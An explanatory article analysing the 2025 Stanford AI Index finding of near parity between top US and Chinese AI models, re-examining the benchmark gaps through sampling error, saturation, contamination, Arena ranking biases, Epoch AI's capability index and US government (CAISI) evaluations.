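# The 2025 AI Index finding that top US and Chinese AI models had reached near parity on benchmarks

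## What the 2025 AI Index reported

The AI Index is a yearly report on the state of artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). The 2025 edition, published on 7 April 2025, compared the best American AI models with the best Chinese ones on four widely used tests. It reported that the American lead had shrunk from between 13.5 and 31.6 percentage points at the end of 2023 to between 0.3 and 8.1 points at the end of 2024. Its summary called this "near parity".

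The models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to whatever a user types. Some can also read images.

### The Index and its readers

The Index began in 2017 as an offshoot of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the eighth edition, has more than 400 pages, with chapters on research, technical performance, the economy, policy, public opinion and other subjects. The comparison of American and Chinese models takes up two pages of the technical performance chapter.

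A steering committee of academics and people from industry directs the Index. In 2025 its co-directors were Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute, and Nestor Maslej of Stanford was editor in chief. The committee also included Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, two companies whose models the Index covers. Stanford HAI describes the Index as an independent initiative.

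The AI Index is written for policymakers, journalists, executives, researchers and the general public. Stanford HAI lists *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian* among the outlets that have cited the Index, and Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity among the companies its staff have briefed. The comparison with China also draws press attention. When the 2026 edition appeared, Rogelberg (2026) led a story in *Fortune* with China's gains on the United States. Few of these readers will work through the technical chapter, so the wording of the summary matters more than it would in an academic paper.

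### The four tests and the Arena

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Because every model faces the same questions, a difference in scores should reflect a difference in ability, provided the testers also ask them in the same way. The Index's comparison uses four benchmarks and one ranking by popular vote.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. One of the easier questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The answer is 76, and the wrong options include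 75.

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, nearly all of them built around an image such as a chart, a medical scan, a chemical structure or a sheet of music. The researchers gave 900 of the questions to 90 final-year college students, who worked on their own subjects and could consult their textbooks. The weakest students scored 76.2%, the middle ones 82.6% and the best 88.6%. The images matter somewhat less than the design suggests, since *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor, found that models could still answer some of the questions without the images.

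*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. A program grades only the model's final answer, by comparing it with the correct one. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven, made up of six pairs of two colours and one pair of yellows. The Index compares models with a human score of 90% on this test, but that score is based on just one person and 20 problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 of them right.

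HumanEval tests programming with 164 short problems, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem describes what a piece of Python code should do. One of the simplest is to add 1 to every number in a list. A computer runs the model's code against a set of checks, 7.7 per problem on average, and the model gets credit only if its code passes all of them. The score in the Index, "Pass@1", is the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt at each.

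The Arena, which the Index still calls by its older name, LMSYS Chatbot Arena, is a public website where a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site has no answer key. It rates each model from these votes, much as chess federations rate players from their wins and losses. By early 2025 users had cast more than a million votes.

### The gaps

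| Test | What it covers | Earlier US lead | Later US lead | Share of the lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) | 2% |
| MMMU | College questions with images | 13.5 points (end of 2023) | 8.1 points (end of 2024) | 60% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) | 7% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 points (end of 2023) | 3.7 points (end of 2024) | 12% |
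| Arena | Users' preferences | 9.26% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) | 18% |

The leads come from the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's report, and the last column divides the later lead by the earlier one. The Arena row is on a different scale from the others because its figures are percentages of a rating rather than differences between two test scores. Its February 2025 figure compares a rating of 1,385 for the top American model, from Google, with 1,362 for the top Chinese model, from DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models.

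On three of the four benchmarks, the remaining lead was small in absolute terms. HumanEval has so few problems that a 3.7-point lead equals six problems. On MMLU's main test set of about 14,000 questions, a 0.3-point lead equals around forty questions.

MMMU is the exception, and "near parity" describes it poorly. The American lead there shrank by less than half, to 8.1 points, which is still larger than the 6.0-point gap between the middle and best student experts in the original study. The best MMMU score rose by 18.8 points during 2024, from 59.4% to the 78.2% achieved by OpenAI's o1. At that pace, the remaining lead equaled about five months of improvement.

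### How the editors gathered the scores

The editors took these scores from other sources rather than running the tests themselves. Stanford HAI normally collects benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories of results, and AI companies' papers, blog posts and product announcements. For MMLU, MATH and HumanEval, the main source was the repository Papers With Code, with one extra MATH score from an OpenAI announcement. MMMU and the Arena each have their own leaderboard. The editors collected the data in early 2025 and state that they assumed the scores companies report "are accurate and factual".

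In the same chapter, the 2025 AI Index gives reasons to doubt the 0.3-point lead on MMLU. Developers sometimes prompt their models in nonstandard ways that raise the score. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU result obtained by having the model reason step by step, which other developers had not done for theirs. Academic researchers who re-tested models on MMLU have found scores that differ from the developers' own by as much as five percentage points, more than fifteen times the reported lead. Such errors could favor either country's models, so they are not evidence that the true lead was larger. But the collected scores cannot establish a difference of a fraction of a point, and it would have been safer to call the two countries' models indistinguishable on MMLU than to report a gap to one decimal place.

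The chart behind the four gaps plots one line for the United States and one for China on each test, from 2022 to 2024, but does not name the models. Many other charts in the chapter label every model. The source line reads only "AI Index, 2025". This also makes the figures harder to check, because a reader cannot tell from the chart which companies built the two models on a given test or whether the models were tested under the same conditions. To find out, readers have to consult the raw data that Stanford HAI publishes alongside the report or match the gaps to scores that developers announced.

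### The wording in different parts of the report

The editors described the same four numbers differently depending on the audience. In the summary at the front of the full report, Stanford HAI put the American lead first: the United States "still leads in producing top AI models", while China "is closing the performance gap". It then said that differences on major benchmarks "such as MMLU and HumanEval" had gone from double digits to near parity. That well-known phrase is defensible for the two tests named, although the 3.7-point gap on HumanEval stretches it a little. The sentence does not mention MMMU. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), a web article of ten highlights for the general public, repeats the passage under the heading "China's Models Catch Up".

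The technical chapter has the boldest heading, "The gap between Chinese and US models closes", and the fullest evidence. It lists all four gaps directly below the heading, including the 8.1-point gap, which had not closed. In the longer discussion, Stanford HAI wrote more mildly that Chinese models "are catching up". The next paragraph repeats the gaps, then covers DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, and doubts about American restrictions on chip sales to China.

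Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), written for policymakers, gives the most cautious of the short versions. It says the gap "has narrowed substantially", to less than ten percentage points "across the board". This is the only short version that is true of all four tests, including MMMU, though it is loose enough to allow a nine-point lead. Of the various phrasings, the Index's figures support only "narrowed substantially" without qualification. "Near parity" holds for MMLU, fairly well for MATH, and less well for the other two tests.

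### What else the Index reported

The 2025 AI Index presented near parity on benchmarks as one comparison among several, not as a general verdict on the two countries. It cited a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions three. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a ciw.news article on the following edition, gives the 2025 figures as 50 for the United States and 30 for China. The gap in private investment was wider, at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China in 2024. China led in the number of research publications and held 69.7% of all AI patents granted as of 2023. The benchmark finding compared only each country's best model, and a country can reach parity on that measure while producing far fewer strong models.

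Stanford HAI also named MMLU and HumanEval as examples of saturated benchmarks, on which the top models score so high that the results hardly separate them. The summary cites these same two tests for near parity. The best recorded score on HumanEval was already 100%. When the leader has no room left to improve, the gap will close as long as the follower keeps improving. MATH was close to saturation too, with a top score of 97.9%. MMMU was the only one of the four on which the best model still had more than twenty points to gain, and the American lead was widest there. One test is too little to establish a pattern, but if the small gaps elsewhere reflected equal ability, one would hope to see a small gap on MMMU too.

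The editors also worried about the quality of the benchmarks. They cited *BetterBench*, a 2024 review of 24 prominent benchmarks by Anka Reuel, who also worked on the Index, and her colleagues. *BetterBench* found that 14 of the 24 lacked any report of statistical significance and 17 lacked scripts for reproducing the results. MMLU did poorly in the review. The editors warned of contamination too, in which test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score.

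Harder tests would allow a better comparison. The chapter includes several, but the editors did not use them to compare the two countries, and the results are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score in the chart, 84.0%, but the chart left out o1, OpenAI's strongest released model of 2024. On the hard portion of BigCodeBench, a more demanding programming test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 33.8 and o1 scored 35.5. This small gap, on a test where both models had much room to improve, is probably the chapter's best support for the finding. The charts for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the most difficult tests of the time, included only American models.

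## Evidence from scores that developers published

Many of the scores behind the four gaps come from companies that tested their own models and published the results. Stanford HAI also lists the best score on record for each benchmark in the same chapter. Subtracting the gap from the record gives the score the best Chinese model would have needed to produce that gap. The reports on three leading Chinese models of late 2024 do not contain this score for MMLU.

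### Reconstructing the gaps

The MMLU record, 92.3%, was held by OpenAI's o1 series, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. A Chinese model would have to score 92.0% for the gap to be 0.3 points.

DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 88.5% for its main model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), Tencent reported 88.4% for its model after basic training and 89.9% after further training to follow instructions. Alibaba's best score in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) was 86.1%. The same check is possible for MATH and HumanEval, but not for MMMU, because these models do not read images.

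| Test | Record | Reported gap | Chinese score needed | Highest score in the three Chinese reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 92.3% | 0.3 points | 92.0% | 89.9% (Hunyuan-Large) |
| MATH | 97.9% | 1.6 points | 96.3% | 90.2% (DeepSeek-V3, on a 500-problem selection) |
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7 points | 96.3% | 90.0% (Hunyuan-Large) |

The MMLU comparison therefore appears to omit o1, although the chart names no models and a Chinese model outside these three reports could have scored 92.0%. It is also unclear which version of o1 scored 92.3%. In a separate chart, Stanford HAI credits that score to o1-preview, an early version, and gives the full o1 only 90.8%. The labels may be swapped, since o1 beats o1-preview on the other three tests in that chart. But even if the record were 90.8%, the 0.3-point gap would require a Chinese score of 90.5%, higher than any in the three reports.

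Another figure in the chapter supports this. Stanford HAI also compared closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It put the closed models' lead on MMLU at 0.1 points at the end of 2024, and attributed most of the narrowing to Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek listed the largest Llama 3.1 model at 88.6%. Adding the 0.1-point lead gives a top score of 88.7%, and subtracting the 0.3-point gap between US and Chinese models from that gives 88.4%, which is Tencent's figure for Hunyuan-Large after basic training. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the editors left out the American model o1 and, among Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and the better version of Hunyuan-Large.

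With o1 and the better Hunyuan-Large score included, the MMLU gap is 2.4 points, eight times the published figure. The American lead had been 17.5 points a year earlier, so it shrank a great deal by either figure.

The gaps on the other two tests, HumanEval and MATH, are harder to reconstruct. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the 100% on HumanEval with a special prompting strategy, and the editors may have excluded it for that reason. Adding the reported gap of 3.7 points to Hunyuan-Large's 90.0% gives an American score of 93.7%, which is plausible for a model with ordinary prompting. On MATH, the 97.9% belongs to OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out in January 2025, after the period the gap covers. The best 2024 score in the chapter is o1's 94.8%, 4.6 points above DeepSeek-V3. No pair of American and Chinese MATH scores in these sources differs by the reported 1.6 points.

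### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, so every score depends partly on luck. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(p(1 − p)/n).

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 90.0% has a standard error of 2.3 points and a score of 93.7% has a standard error of 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points, so the reported gap of 3.7 points is only 1.2 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from a Chinese lead of about two points to an American lead of almost ten.

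This calculation treats the two results as independent, but both models faced the same problems, so it is better to count only the problems that one model solved and the other failed. The six-problem gap could be a six-to-zero split, in which the American model solved six problems that the Chinese model failed and the reverse never happened. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. The probability is 7% for a seven-to-one split and 11% for an eight-to-two split. The published scores do not show the actual split.

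MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, so its scores are much more precise. At 88.5%, the standard error is 0.27 points for one score and 0.38 points for the difference between two, which is still more than the reported gap of 0.3 points. Counting only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong makes the comparison slightly more precise here too. Each model misses about 1,600 questions, and the gap amounts to 42. It would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 460 questions. The models would then have to share about 86% of their mistakes, which seems unlikely for models from different companies.

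None of this casts doubt on whether the gap narrowed. At the end of 2023, the HumanEval gap was 31.6 points, which is more than five times its standard error whatever the two scores were.

Sampling error does not in itself favor either country, but comparing each country's highest score slightly favors the United States. The highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck, and American institutions produced more notable models in 2024, so they had more chances at a lucky score.

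### Saturation

Near the top of a scale, a small gap in points can mean a large difference in reliability. If two models scored 97.9% and 96.3%, the gap would be 1.6 points, the same as the one on MATH. The stronger model would get 21 questions in a thousand wrong and the weaker one 37, about 1.8 times as many. At 60.0% and 58.4%, the same gap would mean only 4% more errors.

A formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, gives an idea of how the made-up pair would compare on a harder test. In this formula, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty:

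P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that anyone who treats a model's average score as a complete summary of its ability is in effect assuming this formula. Under the formula, a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the questions on each test are equally hard. A score of 97.9% means odds of about 47 to 1, and 96.3% means odds of 26 to 1, so the factor is 1.8. On a test where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one would score 64%, a gap of 14 points instead of 1.6.

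Saturation therefore makes the trailing country's models look closer to the leader's than they are, and in 2024 the trailing country was China. The formula is too simple to give a corrected figure for MATH or MMLU, but it explains how American and Chinese models could nearly tie on those tests while the American models led clearly elsewhere.

### Prompts, versions and retests

Unusual prompting produced the record score of 100% on HumanEval. The same strategy, with the same Claude model, also produced the chapter's best result on GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Both records belong to a US model, so if the editors did use the HumanEval score, it widened the gap between the top US and Chinese models.

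The Chinese reports also show discrepancies in MMLU scores, though smaller than the five-point ones academics found when they retested models. Tencent listed the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 405B at 87.3%, while DeepSeek listed it at 88.6%. DeepSeek measured GPT-4o at 87.2%, compared with 88.0% in the Index's chart of OpenAI results. Hunyuan-Large gained 1.5 points between its two stages of training. Each of these differences is larger than the 0.3-point gap the Index reported between the top US and Chinese models on MMLU.

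Published scores for the same model differ much more on MATH. The Index's chart gives GPT-4o 60.3%, whereas DeepSeek measured 74.6% on a 500-problem subset. Different model versions, problems and prompts may all have contributed. Because one model's score can vary by 14 points, a 1.6-point gap between the top US and Chinese models means little.

DeepSeek's tests do not look rigged, although developers have a motive to choose settings that suit their own models. DeepSeek took its MMLU prompts from a public OpenAI set and applied the same limit on answer length to every model. It also reported a higher mathematics score for GPT-4o than OpenAI's own chart did.

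### Contamination and faulty questions

All four benchmarks are public, so their questions could have contaminated any model's training data. Stanford HAI cites a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination in many models' GSM8K results. Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Alibaba removed a training text if it shared at least 13 tokens (words or parts of words) with a test question in the same order, and if these made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two texts. This rule catches copies and light edits, but a thorough paraphrase or a translation into Chinese could get past it.

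Newer questions offer a partial check for contamination because they have had little time to leak into training data. DeepSeek tested models on LiveCodeBench programming problems from August to November 2024 only. DeepSeek-V3 solved 40.5% of them using step-by-step reasoning, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36.3% and GPT-4o at 33.4%. Contamination is therefore probably not the main reason that Chinese models had drawn close to these two American ones in programming. The result doesn't rule out contamination on MMLU or MATH, where leaked questions could have raised either country's scores.

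Some benchmark questions contain errors. Truong and colleagues looked for them in nine tests, four of which came from MMLU. Their method flags a question when models that do well on the rest of the test tend to get it wrong. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each test. In the test with the highest share of flawed questions, they found flaws in 42 of the 50, or 84%. That rate applies only to the flagged questions and is a poor guide to the error rate of a whole benchmark. For GSM8K, the researchers cite an estimate that about 5% of all questions are invalid, and in their own data earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions, or 9%, as invalid.

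In the MMLU subjects, the reviewers found medical questions that refer to a missing photograph and an answer key that wrongly listed blood lactate as falling during intense exercise. Some questions lost their correct answer when someone cut the original five options to four. In GSM8K, a grading program rejected "$7.00" because the answer key had "$7".

Flaws like these can reorder models that all score close to the ceiling. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the corrections and second from the top after them. The errors hurt a Chinese model here, but they would also have hurt an American model that formatted its answers the same way. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, DeepSeek measured 89.1% for DeepSeek-V3, 88.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88.0% for GPT-4o, which left the three about as close as they were on the original.

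Bias in a test's content is more likely to favor one side. The Index cites an estimate that 28% of MMLU questions rely on Western cultural knowledge. On C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam, DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.5%, about ten points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. DeepSeek says that it devoted more of the model's training to Chinese knowledge, and that this somewhat weakened its English factual knowledge. Comparisons based on English-language tests will tend to understate what Chinese models can do for Chinese users.

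### Results on harder tests

Tests that leave the best models room to improve are better evidence, and some of them support convergence. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, the 1.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and o1 is within the noise. o1 scored 35.5 with high reasoning effort, 32.8 with medium and 34.5 with low, so its score did not rise steadily with effort, and the 2.7-point difference between high and medium was larger than the gap between the two models. On the full benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o tied for first place at 56.1.

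DeepSeek-R1's lead on MMLU-Pro is also impressive. It finished 3.7 points ahead of the runner-up, o1-mini, though o1 itself was missing from the chart.

On three other tests, the result depends on which American models are compared. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and it is a subset of GPQA, a benchmark that did much better than MMLU in the *BetterBench* review. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real problems in existing software.

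| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | OpenAI reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 16.0% | 9.3% | 74.4% (o1) |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 65.0% | 49.9% | 77.3% (o1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 50.8% | 38.8% | 71.7% (o3) |

The first three columns of scores are DeepSeek's own measurements, from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The last column comes from Stanford HAI, which took the figures from OpenAI.

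DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on all three tests. It scored much higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, but 5.9 points lower in science and 8.8 points lower in software engineering. "Near parity" fairly describes this group as a whole, but OpenAI's reasoning models led DeepSeek-V3 by 18 to 35 points. The Index's MMLU comparison apparently left out one of these reasoning models.

The 71.7% on SWE-bench came from o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but had made available only to safety testers. Scores on this test also depend on the software that lets a model read and edit files, and DeepSeek's setup may have differed from OpenAI's. DeepSeek ran its own model and Claude in the same framework, so the 8.8-point gap between them is a better comparison, and it is close to the 8.1-point gap on MMMU. But an agent built on o1 was also far ahead, at 64.6%.

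DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 scored eight points higher on MMLU-Pro than DeepSeek-V3, which was less than a month old. DeepSeek had already used an internal version of R1 to generate training data for V3, so at the end of 2024 both DeepSeek and OpenAI had reasoning models that the public could not yet use.

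## Evidence from user votes and independent testing

The Arena avoids two weaknesses of developer-reported scores. Companies do not grade their own models there, and users make up the questions, so no fixed list can leak into training data. Independent testers don't rely on companies' reported scores either, and some keep their questions secret. In both kinds of evidence, the best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. Testers who measure the gap in time have mostly estimated it at four to eight months.

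### How votes become Arena scores

Arena chooses which two models to compare. Voters can keep chatting with both before they pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site deals with this. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once. On the chess-style scale that the site publishes, the expected win rate of the higher-scoring model is

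1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

In February 2025, the top American model scored 1,385 and the top Chinese model 1,362. With a gap of 23 points, users would prefer the American model's answer about 53% of the time, leaving ties aside.

The 2025 AI Index expressed the same gap as 1.70%, but that percentage means little because the formula for predicting win rates uses only the difference between two scores. The site could add the same number to every score, or subtract it, without changing any prediction. If it subtracted 1,000, the two scores would be 385 and 362 and the gap would be 6.4%, but the win rate would still be 53%. The fall from 9.26% to 1.70% does reflect a real narrowing, although the size of both percentages depends on where the site starts its scale.

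Even a correct win rate measures what users like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do. If both models answer an everyday question well, users vote according to taste, so two models can nearly tie on such questions and still differ greatly on hard ones. The conversations also include far more English than Chinese (77% versus 5% in January 2024).

### The comparison in the 2026 AI Index

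Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two countries using Arena ratings, which are based on user votes. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report put the gap at 39 points, or 2.7%, and said it "has effectively closed". Under Arena's rating formula, a gap of that size means users would prefer the American model 56% of the time.

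The new edition also puts the February 2025 gap at 5 points instead of 23, with OpenAI's o1 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400. Unlike the 2025 edition, it uses a version of the ranking with "style control", a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the effect of things like length and formatting on the votes. The adjustment also changed the American leader, which had been a Google model in the 2025 edition. In the adjusted figures, the American lead grew from 5 points to 39 in thirteen months. The lead was still modest, but "effectively closed" poorly describes a gap that had become almost eight times as large.

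The same chapter says that the gap between closed and open-weight models "reopened". That gap grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for the higher-rated model. This gap and the US–China gap had both widened and differed by only ten points, but the editors described them in opposite terms. They also gave the 49 points as both 3.3%, which is the result of dividing by the higher score, and 3.4%, which is the result of dividing by the lower score.

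Stanford HAI added that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. This seems overstated for the Arena. State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, wrote before its October 2026 edition that Chinese models had reached the top five but none had taken and held first place.

### Private testing on the Arena

Companies have some influence over their Arena scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of the site's comparisons and 243 models, and found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in early 2025.

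Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. The researchers demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 15 points too high. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That difference is about as large as the gap between the United States and China in March 2026.

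In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators disputed several of the researchers' claims. They argued that the bias from picking the best version "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. They promised to state openly that every company may test several versions. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would also mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

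New votes correct for luck, but not for a company choosing the version that Arena voters like best, because voters will keep preferring that version. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the Arena's first public reply did not address what he saw as the main problem, which was that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

Unequal access to Arena data probably favors the United States in the comparison with China. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data the Arena generated, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers had a stake in the result because they work at Cohere,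 whose open-weight models compete on the Arena, but the experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It extends the Rasch model by giving each benchmark two properties, a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

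Epoch AI estimates these values together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score and counted back to the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

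The scores behind a later analysis by Epoch AI, from 1 September 2026, allow a direct check of the 2025 AI Index:

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Yi-34B, 117.0 | GPT-4, 126.2 | 9.2 points |
| End of 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | o1, 142.7 | 9.6 points |
| End of January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 points |
| End of 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 8.6 points |
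| End of July 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 points |

On this scale, the American lead did not shrink between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the period in which the Index reported a move to near parity. The lead held because of o1, which was trained to reason at length. Among models without such training, the lead at the end of 2024 was only 2.0 points, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash just ahead of DeepSeek-V3. The scores for 2023 are rough (the 90% interval for Yi-34B runs from 110 to 120), so the 9.2-point lead for that year could be off by several points. Still, "near parity" describes late January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, better than it describes December 2024.

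The lag in months did shrink during 2024. By Epoch AI's counting rule, DeepSeek-V3 was about three and a half months behind when it came out, down from 14 months the previous May. That is slightly below the published minimum of four months because Epoch AI has since re-estimated the scores. The best American score hardly rose for more than a year after GPT-4, and then OpenAI's first reasoning models raised it quickly. A gap of nine or ten points therefore corresponded to a long lag at first and a short one later.

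Since September 2024 the frontier has risen 14 points a year, so the average lag of seven months equals about 8 points. This is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released seven months later. Converting months to points is only approximate. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points but only four months, because new closed models were coming out in quick succession.

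### Tests by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Department of Commerce, has evaluated several Chinese models. It downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own cloud servers, so it doesn't have to rely on the developers' scores.

The first large comparison by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in September 2025, the best American model beat DeepSeek-V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

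In December 2025 CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but said it was still behind the leading American models. The two countries looked nearly level on MMLU-Pro, where Kimi scored 89.3% and the best American model 90.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0% and the best American model 73.5%.

CAISI first published a lag in months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind, with abilities similar to those of GPT-5. These are some of its results next to those of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison:

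| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| PortBench | Translating programs into another language | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% | 39 |

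CAISI estimated the 32% from part of the test. It kept the PortBench tasks private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks came from a set that only a few outsiders may have seen. The large gaps on these two tests could mean that DeepSeek's training was better suited to well-known tests, but the largest gap was on the hacking challenges, which are public. Difficulty probably explains more of the gaps than secrecy does, since both models scored near the maximum in mathematics and science.

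CAISI fitted the Rasch model to the results to give each AI model a single ability score, on a scale like the Arena's. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That gap implies that the American model's odds of success on any given task would be about 14 times DeepSeek's.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February in cybersecurity. These results imply a lag of six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

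CAISI is an interested party. The White House has directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the 2025 results with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also gives a fifth of the total weight in its tests to cybersecurity, where Chinese models do relatively badly. The Chinese developers' own results are more favorable. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models only two months older, and Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding.

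There are still reasons to give CAISI's estimates some weight. It chose the tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. Epoch AI, which is not part of the government, also gave V4 Pro almost the same score as GPT-5 (149.2 versus 150.0).

### How a small gap can be a lag of months

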